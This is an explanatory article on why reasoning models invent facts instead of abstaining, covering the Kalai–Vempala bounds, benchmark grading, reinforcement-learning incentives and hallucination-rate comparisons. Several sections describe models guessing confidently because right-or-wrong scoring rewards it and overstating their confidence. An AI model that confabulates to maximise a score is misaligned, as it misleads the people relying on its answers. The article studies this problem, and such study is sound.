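# Confabulation and Abstention in Reasoning Models That Lack a Needed Fact

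## What can a reasoning model do when it lacks a fact it needs?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, one piece at a time, what comes next. When a question depends on a fact the model lacks, the model may write a fluent, specific answer that is false, and most readers cannot tell it from a true one. Researchers use the word *hallucination* for any false statement that a model presents as fact, whatever the cause. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reports that GPT-5 hallucinates significantly less than earlier models, especially when it reasons, but still does it.

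A *reasoning model* is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), to write out a long series of reasoning steps, called a *chain of thought*, before it answers. The model can use these steps to work out a missing fact from facts it does have, but it can also use them to build an elaborate case for a fact it has made up.

### How facts get into a model

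Training begins with *pretraining*. Developers run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it assigns a higher probability to each word given the words before it. The model learns facts because they improve these predictions. For example, linking Paris with France helps it predict sentences about Paris, so training stores that link in the weights. The model's answer to a factual question then depends on the probability it assigns to each possible answer after reading the question, which *Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms* (2025) writes as p(answer | question).

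It is only partly clear where a model stores facts. *The Future of Facts* (2026) summarizes research that traces them to the network's MLP layers, which process the internal representation of each word separately, and that finds better recall in larger models. *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2025) describes facts and language patterns as tangled together across billions of opaque parameters, which makes any single fact hard to inspect or correct. In the experiments of *LMEnt* (2025), a model kept both learning and forgetting facts as pretraining proceeded.

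*Stored knowledge* means the facts a model can produce from its weights, without a search engine or a document in the prompt. Whether a model can produce a fact may depend on the question. A model may answer that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, yet fail when asked which famous band played its first gig there. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) measured how common this is, using 13 models and 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They gave each model the original passage up to just before the fact, and counted the fact as encoded if the model could supply it. Frontier models such as GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts. The researchers then asked ordinary questions about the same facts, in two phrasings and in both directions. Without a chain of thought, these models failed on roughly a quarter to a third of the facts.

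So a large share of apparent ignorance is a failure to recall facts the model has encoded. But Wikipedia is an easy test, since its facts are fairly prominent and developers tend to include it in their training text. A model that has encoded nearly all of Wikipedia may still have encoded nothing about a village schoolteacher or an unpublished measurement.

### What training for reasoning adds

Developers then refine the pretrained model in a second phase, *post-training*. For reasoning models, the core of this phase is *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. The model writes a chain of thought and a final answer to a problem, such as one in mathematics, and a program compares the answer with the correct one. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the standard form, in which the reward is 1 if the two match and 0 if they don't. Training adjusts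 the weights to make rewarded outputs more likely. The program checks only the final answer, and "I don't know" earns the same zero as a wrong answer, which creates an incentive to guess.

The Chinese company DeepSeek published a much-studied recipe of this kind in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its experimental version, R1-Zero, went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, with no human-written examples of reasoning. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that the model still began to check its own results and switch strategy partway through, with lines such as "Wait, let me reconsider". Its output also mixed languages and was hard to read, so DeepSeek added further stages of training to produce R1.

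Training a model to reason is not meant to teach it facts, such as those of geography. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) cites evidence that this training may work more by activating abilities already latent in the pretrained model than by adding substantial new knowledge. A fact the model did not learn in pretraining is therefore probably still missing afterwards.

Reasoning can help a model recall facts that it already stores in its weights. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested models whose reasoning can be switched on or off, so the weights were the same in both conditions. With reasoning on, the models reached correct answers to simple factual questions that they hardly ever reached with it off, even over 100 attempts. This is partly because a model tends to write down related facts as it reasons, which helps it recall the right one. When those related facts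 were false, the final answer was more likely to be false too.

### Recall, derivation, confabulation, abstention

A reasoning model might be asked for the boiling point of undecane, a liquid hydrocarbon whose molecules are chains of eleven carbon atoms. A model that has stored the figure, about 196 °C, can *recall* it, perhaps after some thinking.

Suppose it has not. The question now meets a *knowledge gap*, a fact that the question needs and that the model has not stored. But the model may well have stored the boiling points of the two neighbouring compounds, decane with ten carbon atoms (about 174 °C) and dodecane with twelve (about 216 °C). Each step along this family adds the same small unit to the chain, and the boiling point climbs smoothly. The midpoint is a sensible estimate:

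(174 + 216) / 2 = 195 °C

That midpoint is one degree too low because the steps shrink slightly as the chain grows, from 22 degrees to 20. The model has used *correct derivation* to produce a fact it never stored.

It could also have written "183 °C" with no basis. This is *confabulation*, a hallucination that fills a knowledge gap with a plausible invention. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) traces the word to clinical medicine, where it describes patients with brain damage who produce false accounts to fill gaps in memory and remain confident in them. Or the model could have answered that it does not know. This is *abstention*, which means declining to give a definite answer because the model does not know or because the question has no answer.

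Models with similar accuracy can differ greatly in how often they answer wrongly and how often they abstain. OpenAI compared two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a set of short, difficult factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. Ranking the models only by their share of right answers would put o4-mini slightly ahead, even though it got about one in four of the questions it attempted right and gpt-5-thinking-mini got nearly half.

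Results from Calderon and colleagues suggest that models can seldom derive a fact they lack. Among facts that models could not produce directly, a chain of thought recovered 40–65% of those they had encoded but only 5–20% of those they had not. Even the smaller figure may overstate how often derivation works, because it can include lucky guesses and facts that the test for encoding missed. But the researchers asked for single facts that they had picked to be hard to guess, so questions like the undecane one were probably rare.

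### Derivable and arbitrary gaps

The undecane gap is *derivable*, meaning that other facts and a regularity connecting them determine the missing value. A gap is *arbitrary* when nothing else the model has stored narrows the answer enough to be useful. The standard example is an obscure person's birthday. Averaging two siblings' birthdays gives no information about a third sibling's.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the paper's authors, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. More thinking would have helped only if it had led the model to abstain.

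Many missing facts can be only partly derived. The year someone finished school, for example, narrows down their year of birth but not the day. Derivation can also fail when it looks reliable. Averaging the melting points of decane (about −30 °C) and dodecane (about −10 °C) gives −20 °C for undecane, but undecane melts at −26 °C. Melting depends on how neatly the molecules pack in the solid, and chains with odd and even numbers of carbon atoms pack differently. It is reasonable for a model to offer −20 °C as a rough estimate, but a model that presents it as the established value has hallucinated. A reader who sees only the final figure cannot tell how the model got it.

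### A missing fact or a slip in reasoning

A model can have the facts it needs and still answer wrongly. For example, it might have both neighbouring boiling points but add them incorrectly and answer 185 °C. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *REIN*, separate such slips from knowledge gaps because the remedies differ. After a slip, a second attempt or a check of the working may well produce the right answer. They argue that when a fact is missing, more reasoning only rationalises an unsupported answer, and the safe course is to abstain. This holds when the missing fact is arbitrary, but more reasoning can help when the fact can be derived. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (2024) similarly distinguishes errors caused by ignorance from errors that a model makes despite having the knowledge, and reports that simple classifiers can tell them apart moderately well.

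People make the second sort of error too. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many answer "two", although they know the ark was Noah's. Kim and colleagues use the psychologists' term for this, *semantic illusion*, and propose testing models for it by rephrasing the same question about ten ways. If the model answers any version correctly, it had access to the knowledge. If it gives a confident wrong answer to every version, they label the error a confabulation. Trying more versions can only move errors out of that category, so the number of confabulations is an upper limit on the number of cases in which the model cannot access the knowledge.

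Huang and colleagues instead sample 16 answers to the same question and treat it as beyond the model's knowledge if all 16 are wrong. With either method, a lucky guess can count as knowledge. Sixteen random guesses at a birthday have about a 4% chance of including the right day, which is tolerable, but 16 at a yes-or-no question are almost certain to include the right answer.

### Calibration

To abstain at the right moments, a model needs a usable estimate of how likely it is to be right. *Calibration* is how closely a model's stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. Suppose a model marks 100 answers "90% sure" and another 100 "60% sure". If 90 of the first group and 60 of the second are correct, the model is perfectly calibrated on that set. If only 70 of the "90% sure" answers are correct, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points on those answers.

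Calibration is different from accuracy. A model that guesses a birthday at random and gives its guess a confidence of 1 in 365 will nearly always be wrong, but it is well calibrated. Calibration can even be easier for a model with less knowledge. OpenAI gives the example of a question in Māori, where a small model with no knowledge of the language can answer "I don't know", while a model with a little knowledge has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right.

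Good calibration also doesn't determine when a model should abstain. Someone still has to choose the confidence level below which the model should decline to answer, and that choice depends on how bad a wrong answer would be. A quiz player might accept an answer with 30% confidence, but a pharmacist would not.

### Safety refusal, and gaps made on purpose

Models also decline to answer when the answer could do harm, whether or not the model could answer correctly. This is called a *safety refusal*. Researchers often count it as a form of abstention. The survey *Know Your Limits* (2024), for example, defines abstention as any refusal to answer a query, including refusals because of potential harm. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) also uses the term broadly, but distinguishes between reasons for declining. A question about when the film *Casino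 Royale* came out is unclear because more than one film has that title. No model can correctly name the author of the novel *Starlight Reverie* because the novel is invented. A model should decline a request for a tutorial on picking a front-door lock because the tutorial is potentially harmful.

The reply can be worded the same way in all of these cases. A model may output "I can't help with that" whether its weights contain all the relevant facts or none of them. This ambiguity is serious for dangerous subjects, because a model that refuses may still have the dangerous facts in its weights.

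Some developers now deliberately try to keep certain facts out of a model. *Pretraining data filtering* means removing documents on a hazardous subject before training, so that the model never learns what they contain. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out text related to biological threats. A program first approved every document with fewer than two terms from a blocklist, which covered about 92% of the pretraining text. A small language model, trained on examples labelled by experts, could then classify the remaining documents so that harmless biology was kept. The strictest version skipped this second step and removed everything the blocklist had flagged. The method appeals most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, because a developer cannot recall the copies after release.

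Filtering therefore deliberately creates knowledge gaps in subjects where some of the people asking may mean harm. A reasoning model might be able to work out part of the missing knowledge from the ordinary science that remains. If it can't, it can abstain, which gives a person who means harm nothing to act on, or it can confabulate an answer that is detailed and confident but wrong. The wrong answer might waste that person's time, but it might also lead a safety tester to believe the model knows something it doesn't.

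## Why would a model guess instead of saying it does not know?

The most developed answer comes from Adam Kalai, a researcher at OpenAI, and Santosh Vempala of the Georgia Institute of Technology, who later extended it with two OpenAI colleagues. They argue that pretraining makes a model tend to make up facts it has never seen, even if every sentence in the training text is true. Post-training could remove this tendency, but developers mostly grade models in ways that reward a guess more than an admission of ignorance.

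### Why generating is harder than judging

A model trained on falsehoods will repeat some of them, but a model can also make up facts when its training text is entirely true. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) assume that the text contains only facts. One of their examples is a post reporting that a woman named Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is working well, because the word is likely. But if a model uses the same probabilities to write whole posts of this kind, most of the lunches it describes will be made up.

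OpenAI's 2025 preprint generalises the argument with a *reduction*, a proof that one task is at least as hard as another. The easier task is to judge whether a statement is valid. Half of the test for it consists of true statements, in the proportions in which they occur in real text, and the other half consists of random plausible falsehoods. Any language model can act as the judge. It accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of plausible falsehoods, and otherwise rejects it. The theorem links the judge's mistakes to the falsehoods the model generates:

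error rate ≥ 2 × (judge's error rate) − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements, so V/E is tiny when there are far more wrong statements than valid ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration.

The factor of 2 comes from the two kinds of mistake the judge can make. If it accepts a falsehood, the model must have given that falsehood a probability above 1/E. The falsehood makes up only 1/(2E) of the test, so it adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the judge's. If the judge rejects a truth, the model must have given that truth very little probability. The model's probabilities add up to 1, so it must have given the rest to other statements. In a calibrated model, most of the rest goes to statements below the cut-off, nearly all of which are false.

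If the training text never mentions a person, a model has no information about their birthday and can do no better than assign each date a probability of 1/365. There are 364 false dates, so the cut-off is 1/364, and every date's probability falls just below it. The judge therefore rejects every date, including the true one. Since the true date makes up half of the test, the judge is wrong half the time. Here δ is zero, so the theorem gives an error rate of at least 2 × ½ − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

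Calibration here concerns the probabilities a model gives to pieces of text, not the confidence it states in words. δ is the gap between the total probability the model gives to all statements above the cut-off and how often such statements occur in real text. Pretraining tends to keep δ small. If the model gave these statements too much total probability, scaling their probabilities down slightly would improve its predictions, and training readily finds such a simple improvement.

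The theorem also covers errors that aren't caused by missing facts. Language models process text in chunks of several letters, which makes letters hard to count. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out in its chain of thought and correctly answered 1. More reasoning can fix this kind of error, but it can't supply a fact the model lacks, such as a person's birthday.

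### Using facts seen once to estimate facts never seen

Because birthdays follow no pattern, the error rate depends on how many of them the training text leaves out. Nobody can count those directly, but a method devised by Alan Turing gives an estimate. Suppose there are ten statements about birthdays, of which five give Einstein's, three give Marie Curie's, one gives a village baker's and one gives a piano tuner's. If you remove one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that the other nine don't mention that person, because two of the ten statements are about people mentioned only once. That share estimates the chance that the next statement will be about someone new.

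Kalai and Vempala turned this estimate into a lower bound on how often a calibrated model invents facts. Their version had no prompts and no option to abstain, and OpenAI's preprint added both. The newer theorem assumes that:

- each question has one right answer, which is equally likely to be any of the possible answers and is unrelated to the answers to other questions;
- the training examples are independent draws from a fixed distribution and contain no errors, although some may read "I don't know";
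- new questions come from the same distribution, and "I don't know" always counts as a valid reply.

For N training examples, the following then holds with a probability of at least 99%:

hallucination rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples whose question no other training example answers, and E is now the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has.

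Suppose the training text contains 100 million statements of birthdays, and 20 million of them are the only mention of that birthday. Then s is 0.20. With 364 wrong dates per person, the second term is about 0.005, and the third is about 0.015. If the model is perfectly calibrated, the bound is

0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015 = 0.18

So at least about 18% of the model's replies to birthday questions will be false. OpenAI's round figure of 20% leaves out small corrections, which matter more when there is less data. With only a million statements, the bound drops below 8%. The theorem also shows that a calibrated model can have an error rate of at most about 20.1% in the 100-million-statement example, so the minimum can't be much higher than 18%.

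*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) tested the relationship in controlled simulations. Hallucination rose roughly in line with the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data. Miao and Kearns then deliberately miscalibrated the models by giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the text, which halved the hallucination rate in some cases. Both results fit the formula. But a simulation can satisfy the theorem's assumptions far better than web text, where documents copy one another and mix facts with errors.

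### What follows for facts seen zero times

The theorem uses facts that appear once in the training text only to estimate how many questions will be about facts that never appear there. The model that OpenAI constructs to prove the ceiling memorises every fact in its training text, including those that appear once, and makes all its errors on facts that never appear. Real models do fail to recall rare facts, but the bound doesn't depend on errors about facts they have seen once.

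No training method can make a model do better than chance on an arbitrary fact that never appears in the training text. The proof is that, because the text contains no information about the answer, the true answer could just as well be drawn at random after training, and the model's answer could then match it only by chance.

A calibrated model can abstain, but it imitates how often people in the training text abstain on a given question, which has little to do with whether the model itself has the fact. If one in ten passages about a certain kind of birthday says the date is unknown, the model in the proof would write "unknown" a tenth of the time for a person it has never seen, and invent a date the rest of the time. So adding honest admissions of ignorance to the pretraining text would not by itself solve the problem.

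The bound is also an average over questions asked in the same proportions as in the training text. A user who asks only about unlisted piano tuners will get a wrong answer almost every time, even though one who asks only about Einstein may never get one. The bound also covers only arbitrary facts. A model that has never seen the boiling point of undecane can still estimate it from neighbouring compounds, and Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate when a rule determines the answer.

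Deliberate filtering also breaks the assumption that questions resemble the training text. If developers remove every document on a subject, no fact about it appears even once, so s for that subject is zero and the bound gives no minimum. Users may still ask about the subject, and every arbitrary fact they ask for will be missing from the training text. The argument that the model can't beat chance on those facts still holds, but the theorem can't predict how often the model will try to answer rather than abstain.

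Invented references to books and articles are among the best-known hallucinations. The bound explains them poorly because authors publicise their work, so most titles appear many times in the training text, on personal pages, in CVs and in other people's bibliographies. Kalai and Vempala conclude that something else must cause these errors, perhaps the limited capacity of a network that must also store many other facts.

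These theorems do not show that hallucination is mathematically inevitable. OpenAI's preprint gives the counterexample of a program that has a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, and it escapes the bound because it is badly calibrated as a predictor of text. Post-training can also worsen a language model's calibration, since the model no longer has to match the statistics of the training text. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. The theorems therefore explain why a freshly pretrained model invents facts, but a finished product that still does so needs a further explanation.

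### Why right-or-wrong grading favours guessing

The second half of the theory concerns how developers score their models. Most *benchmarks*, the standard tests for comparing models, give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model's best guess has probability c of being right, guessing scores c points on average and abstaining scores 0, so guessing is better whenever c is above zero. On 1,000 birthday questions, a model that guesses at random will get about 3 right and 997 wrong, and will still outscore a model that abstains on all of them.

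In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) checked how common this kind of grading is. They examined ten benchmarks from four popular leaderboards as of June 2025, including GPQA (graduate-level science questions), SWE-bench (repairs to real software) and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine of the ten gave no credit for abstaining. On SWE-bench, for example, a model scores zero whether it submits a faulty repair or admits that it could not find a working one.

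The exception, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real user requests on a 10-point scale. Its instructions give 5 or 6 points to a fair reply that may contain hallucinations, and 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user. An admission of ignorance could easily score 3 or 4, so even this test may favour a made-up answer.

The researchers looked at only ten benchmarks, which they chose by hand. They also note that HELM, a large collection of tests that one of the leaderboards draws from, includes some where abstaining is correct. In one, a Christian and a Muslim both flee the scene of a bombing, and the model has to say who probably planted the bomb. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. But developers rarely advertise their scores on such tests.

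A benchmark influences models indirectly, because developers use its scores to choose training data, model designs and training methods. If a method halves a model's false answers but lowers its accuracy by two points, a team competing for a place on a leaderboard has a reason to drop the method.

### When a guess is worth the risk

Penalising wrong answers changes the calculation. Let a correct answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer −k. A model with confidence c in its answer can expect to score

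c × 1 − (1 − c) × k

Answering is worthwhile when this is above zero. Rearranging gives c(1 + k) > k, so the model should answer only if

c > k/(1 + k)

With a penalty of 3, the break-even point is 3/4. A model that is 60% confident would expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from answering, so it should abstain. The same model should answer if the penalty is only 1:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answer only if confidence exceeds | Expected score from answering at 60% confidence | Better choice |
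|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | answer |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | answer |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | abstain |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 | abstain |

This rule assumes that the model's confidence is accurate. If the model is right only 40% of the time when it is 60% confident, it will lose points by answering even when the penalty is 1.

OpenAI's preprint instead starts from a confidence target, t. It proposes adding an instruction to each question that tells the model to answer only if its confidence is above t, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. A target of 0.75 gives a penalty of 0.75/0.25 = 3, as in the table (the preprint misprints this as 2). Kalai and colleagues later recast the rule as a reward, with 1 point for a correct answer, t points for abstaining and 0 for a mistake. At a target of 0.75, the model with 60% confidence would average 0.6 points by answering and get 0.75 by abstaining, so it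 should again abstain.

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea. India's engineering entrance exam, the JEE, uses them, and the American SAT once did. The researchers' new proposal is to state the penalty rule in each question, which they call an *open rubric*, and to apply it to the main benchmarks rather than to separate tests of hallucination. A model given the rule can guess when mistakes carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high.

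### How the incentive enters training for reasoning

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards normally uses the same right-or-wrong grading, but it uses the score to update the model's weights.

Common versions of this training have the model attempt a question several times and compare each attempt's reward with the group's average. Suppose a model abstains in eight of 16 attempts and guesses in the other eight, and one guess is right. If a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, the average reward is 1/16. The correct guess is 15/16 above average, so training makes it more likely. The other 15 attempts are each 1/16 below average, so training makes them less likely. Added together, the eight guesses are 15/16 − 7/16 = 1/2 above average, while the eight abstentions are 8/16 = 1/2 below. Training therefore shifts the model from abstaining towards guessing, even though seven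 of its eight guesses were wrong.

The effect is weaker for a purely arbitrary fact. Sixteen random guesses at a birthday will usually all be wrong, so every attempt scores zero and training doesn't favor guessing over abstaining. Training encourages guessing mainly through questions on which a guess sometimes succeeds, such as a mathematics problem whose answer is a small whole number. The theory doesn't settle whether a habit of guessing learned on such problems carries over to birthdays, so that has to be tested by experiment.

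Training on human preferences can also encourage guessing. People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones and that the reward model learns this bias. Language models used as graders tend to favour longer answers and sometimes mark a fluent fabrication as correct. A persuasive false answer can then earn full credit, which makes guessing more attractive than the break-even rule implies. However, OpenAI's preprint cites studies in which training on human preferences made models repeat fewer conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, so the method can either increase or reduce false answers overall.

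### Objections

In a talk about the OpenAI preprint, Vempala described the work as "entirely theoretical", a criticism that applies more to the part about incentives. That part proves that a model which maximises its score under right-or-wrong grading will guess, but it does not measure how much of the guessing by actual models results from such grading. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) observes that the theory names both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes without separating them empirically. It compares questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. A model can retrieve little in either case, but the honest reply differs, which gives researchers a way to tell the two causes apart. The study presents this as a complement to the theory, not a correction.

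The incentive to guess is clearly not overwhelming. OpenAI released a model that abstains on about half of the SimpleQA questions, and loses a little accuracy by doing so, while leaderboards still ranked models mainly by accuracy. Developers have other reasons to care about false answers, including customers who notice them. It is still plausible that such models would be more common if the scoring favoured them, but nobody has yet shown how large the difference would be.

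OpenAI argues that improving accuracy alone will not eliminate hallucinations, as some people expect it to, because no model can reach 100% accuracy on real questions when some have no answer that anyone could find. Access to a search engine reduces the gaps in a model's knowledge, but a model that searches and finds nothing still scores more by guessing. The argument is convincing for unlisted birthdays but weaker for subjects where a search nearly always succeeds.

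Several good tests for hallucination already exist, but OpenAI argues that they have little effect because hundreds of other tests reward guessing. It therefore proposes changing the main benchmarks rather than only adding another hallucination test. Some developers have started to report scores that penalise errors. For example, Kalai and colleagues cite the "net score" in Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.6, which subtracts a point for each wrong answer.

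Kalai and colleagues tested a simple remedy for hallucination on four models to see whether new scoring would change what developers choose. Each model answered a question twice, checked whether its answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. On the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA, all four models made fewer errors with the remedy, but their accuracy also fell, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 49% to 42% for GPT-5. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the remedy. With a penalty of 1 point per error, all four models scored higher with it, even when the questions didn't mention the penalty.

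When the questions did state the rule, the remedy helped at every penalty the researchers tried, including zero. The result at zero is less impressive because the researchers used a different method there. Abstaining makes no sense when mistakes are free, so they had the model pick the better of its two answers, which was unlikely to lower accuracy.

The same experiment suggests that a clear scoring rule is not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the remedy, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question. They abstained more as the penalty rose, but still far too rarely, because they overestimated their chances of being right. A model that makes this mistake can follow the break-even rule faithfully and still confabulate. Nobody had trained these models on the stated penalties, and such training might improve their judgement.

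Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely include a confidence target in their questions. A model that abstains well when the instructions state a penalty for wrong answers may still guess when someone just asks for a date. A developer could choose a penalty for each setting without stating it, but would then have to judge how much harm each kind of error does. The scoring also allows only for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. A reply such as "some time in autumn, I think" would have been true and useful to the person asking about Kalai's birthday, but a grader looking for an exact date would give it no credit.

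## Do reasoning models make up facts more often than other models?

Some reasoning models make up facts more often than other models, and some do so far less often. In OpenAI's own tests in April 2025, two new reasoning models gave more false answers about people than an earlier reasoning model had. By late 2026, two reasoning models from Google had the lowest hallucination rates on a leading test of factual knowledge. Both results fit the theory that a model's guessing depends on how developers reward it when it lacks an answer.

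People disagree partly because they use "hallucination rate" for several different quantities, and a model can do well on one and very badly on another.

### How the definition changes the ranking

Suppose three models each face the same 100 questions:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 50 | 40 | 80 |
| Wrong | 45 | 10 | 19 |
| Abstained | 5 | 50 | 1 |
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 45% | 10% | 19% |
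| Wrong answers as a share of attempted questions | 47% | 20% | 19% |
| Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly | 90% | 17% | 95% |

B gives the fewest false answers as a share of all questions, which measures how often users will get one. C narrowly beats B when false answers are counted as a share of attempted questions, which measures how far users can trust an answer once the model has given it. Counting false answers as a share of the questions a model didn't answer correctly comes closest to measuring whether it confabulates or abstains at a knowledge gap. C does worst on this measure because it guessed on 19 of the 20 questions it couldn't answer.

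C gave fewer than half as many false answers as A, despite its 95% rate. The models' rates also cover different questions. C's rate covers only the 20 questions it failed, which are probably among the hardest, while B's covers 60. Some wrong answers don't come from a knowledge gap, since a model can fail to recall a fact it has stored.

### The 2025 reports

The alarm in 2025 came from PersonQA, OpenAI's set of questions about people, which draws on publicly available facts. The system card for o3 and o4-mini, the document in which OpenAI reported its safety tests of the two models, gives each model an accuracy score and a hallucination rate. It describes the rate only as a check on how often the model hallucinated. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card*, reproduces the figures, which are in the top two rows here:

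| | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| Hallucination rate | 16% | 33% | 48% |
| Remainder | 37% | 8% | 16% |
| Wrong answers as a share of attempted questions | 25% | 36% | 57% |
| Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly | 30% | 80% | 75% |

OpenAI's two figures add up to 63% for o1 and 92% for o3, so they appear to be shares of all questions, with abstentions and other non-answers making up the rest. The bottom two rows are based on that interpretation.

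OpenAI expected o4-mini to do worse than the others because smaller models know less about the world. It explained o3's result by saying that the model makes more claims overall, and so makes more accurate claims and more false ones. The results support this, since on 100 questions o3 would attempt 29 more than o1, getting 12 more right and 17 more wrong. But this doesn't explain why o3 attempted so many more questions, and OpenAI said more research was needed to find the cause.

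o3 looks worse in the bottom row than it did in the headlines. When o1 couldn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one about 30% of the time. o3 did so about 80% of the time, slightly more often than the much less knowledgeable o4-mini.

The blog post *Are Reasoning Models Hallucinating More?*, written days after OpenAI released o3-pro in 2025, argues that reasoning probably wasn't the cause. GPT-4o, which OpenAI did not train for complex reasoning, showed the same combination of fewer refusals and more hallucinations. GPT-4.5, another non-reasoning model, declined to answer less often but also hallucinated less. The post concludes that something in OpenAI's training, which it couldn't identify, had made several of the company's models overconfident.

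PersonQA results for GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 support the argument. Techzine's *New OpenAI models hallucinate more often than their predecessors* gives hallucination rates of 30% for GPT-4o and 19% for GPT-4.5. Reasoning models had both the lowest rate, 16% for o1, and the two highest, 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini. However, these figures all come from one company's internal test, about which Willison could find few published details. He doubted that the rise from o1 to o3 was interesting enough to deserve so much coverage.

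OpenAI's next small reasoning model, by contrast, gave fewer wrong answers than its predecessor. The GPT-5 system card lists gpt-5-thinking-mini as the successor to o4-mini. On SimpleQA, abstention rose from 1% for o4-mini to 52% for gpt-5-thinking-mini, with little change in accuracy. Among the questions each model did not answer correctly, the share with wrong answers rather than abstentions fell from 99% to 33%.

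Both models reason before they answer, so a reasoning model can either guess almost every time or abstain on half the questions. The comparison doesn't show what OpenAI changed in training.

### AA-Omniscience in 2025

Artificial Analysis, a company that runs the same tests on models from many developers, provides a broader comparison. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from law to software engineering. The models get no search engine or documents, so they must answer from stored knowledge or what they can derive from it.

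One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in millions of British thermal units per short ton, to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8. A grading model marks "25" as partially correct, "28.0" as incorrect, and a reply such as "I'm not certain" as not attempted. The instructions tell each tested model that admitting it does not know is better than giving a wrong answer.

The benchmark defines its hallucination rate as

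incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

This is the share of questions not answered correctly, as in the bottom row of the 100-question example. A second score, the Omniscience Index, subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, so each error carries a 1-point penalty.

Only three of the 36 models in the paper scored above zero on the index. A program that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth. GPT-5, set to reason at length, tied for the highest accuracy at 39% but had a hallucination rate of 81%. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, was only 16% accurate but had a much lower hallucination rate of 26%.

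The threefold gap between those rates narrows or disappears under the other definitions. GPT-5 failed to answer 61% of the questions correctly and gave a wrong answer to 81% of those, or about 49% of all questions. The same calculation gives 22% for Haiku. Leaving partially correct answers aside, GPT-5 was wrong on about 56% of the questions it attempted and Haiku on about 58%, so although Haiku abstained far more often, the answers it did give were no more reliable than GPT-5's.

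Reasoning models did not consistently score higher or lower than other models. Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model without reasoning training, scored higher on the index than the reasoning model Kimi K2 Thinking. Larger models tended to know more, but Jackson and colleagues found that they did not consistently hallucinate less. Overall intelligence, as measured by the company's combined index of ten other tests, was not a reliable predictor either. GPT-5 generated and filtered the questions, which might have biased the results in favor of some models.

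Soon afterwards, Google's Gemini 3 Pro took first place with an index of 13. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* attributes the lead mainly to accuracy, which was 14 percentage points higher than that of Grok 4, the previous best. Gemini 3 Pro's hallucination rate was 88%. Like model C in the 100-question example, it answered more questions correctly than its rivals but usually guessed when it didn't know the answer.

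### Where matters stood in late 2026

The best rates then fell quickly. On an April 2026 version of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, a reasoning version of Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate, at 17%. Gemini 4 Argon came out in September, and Artificial Analysis credited the model's gains partly to fewer hallucinations (*Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026).

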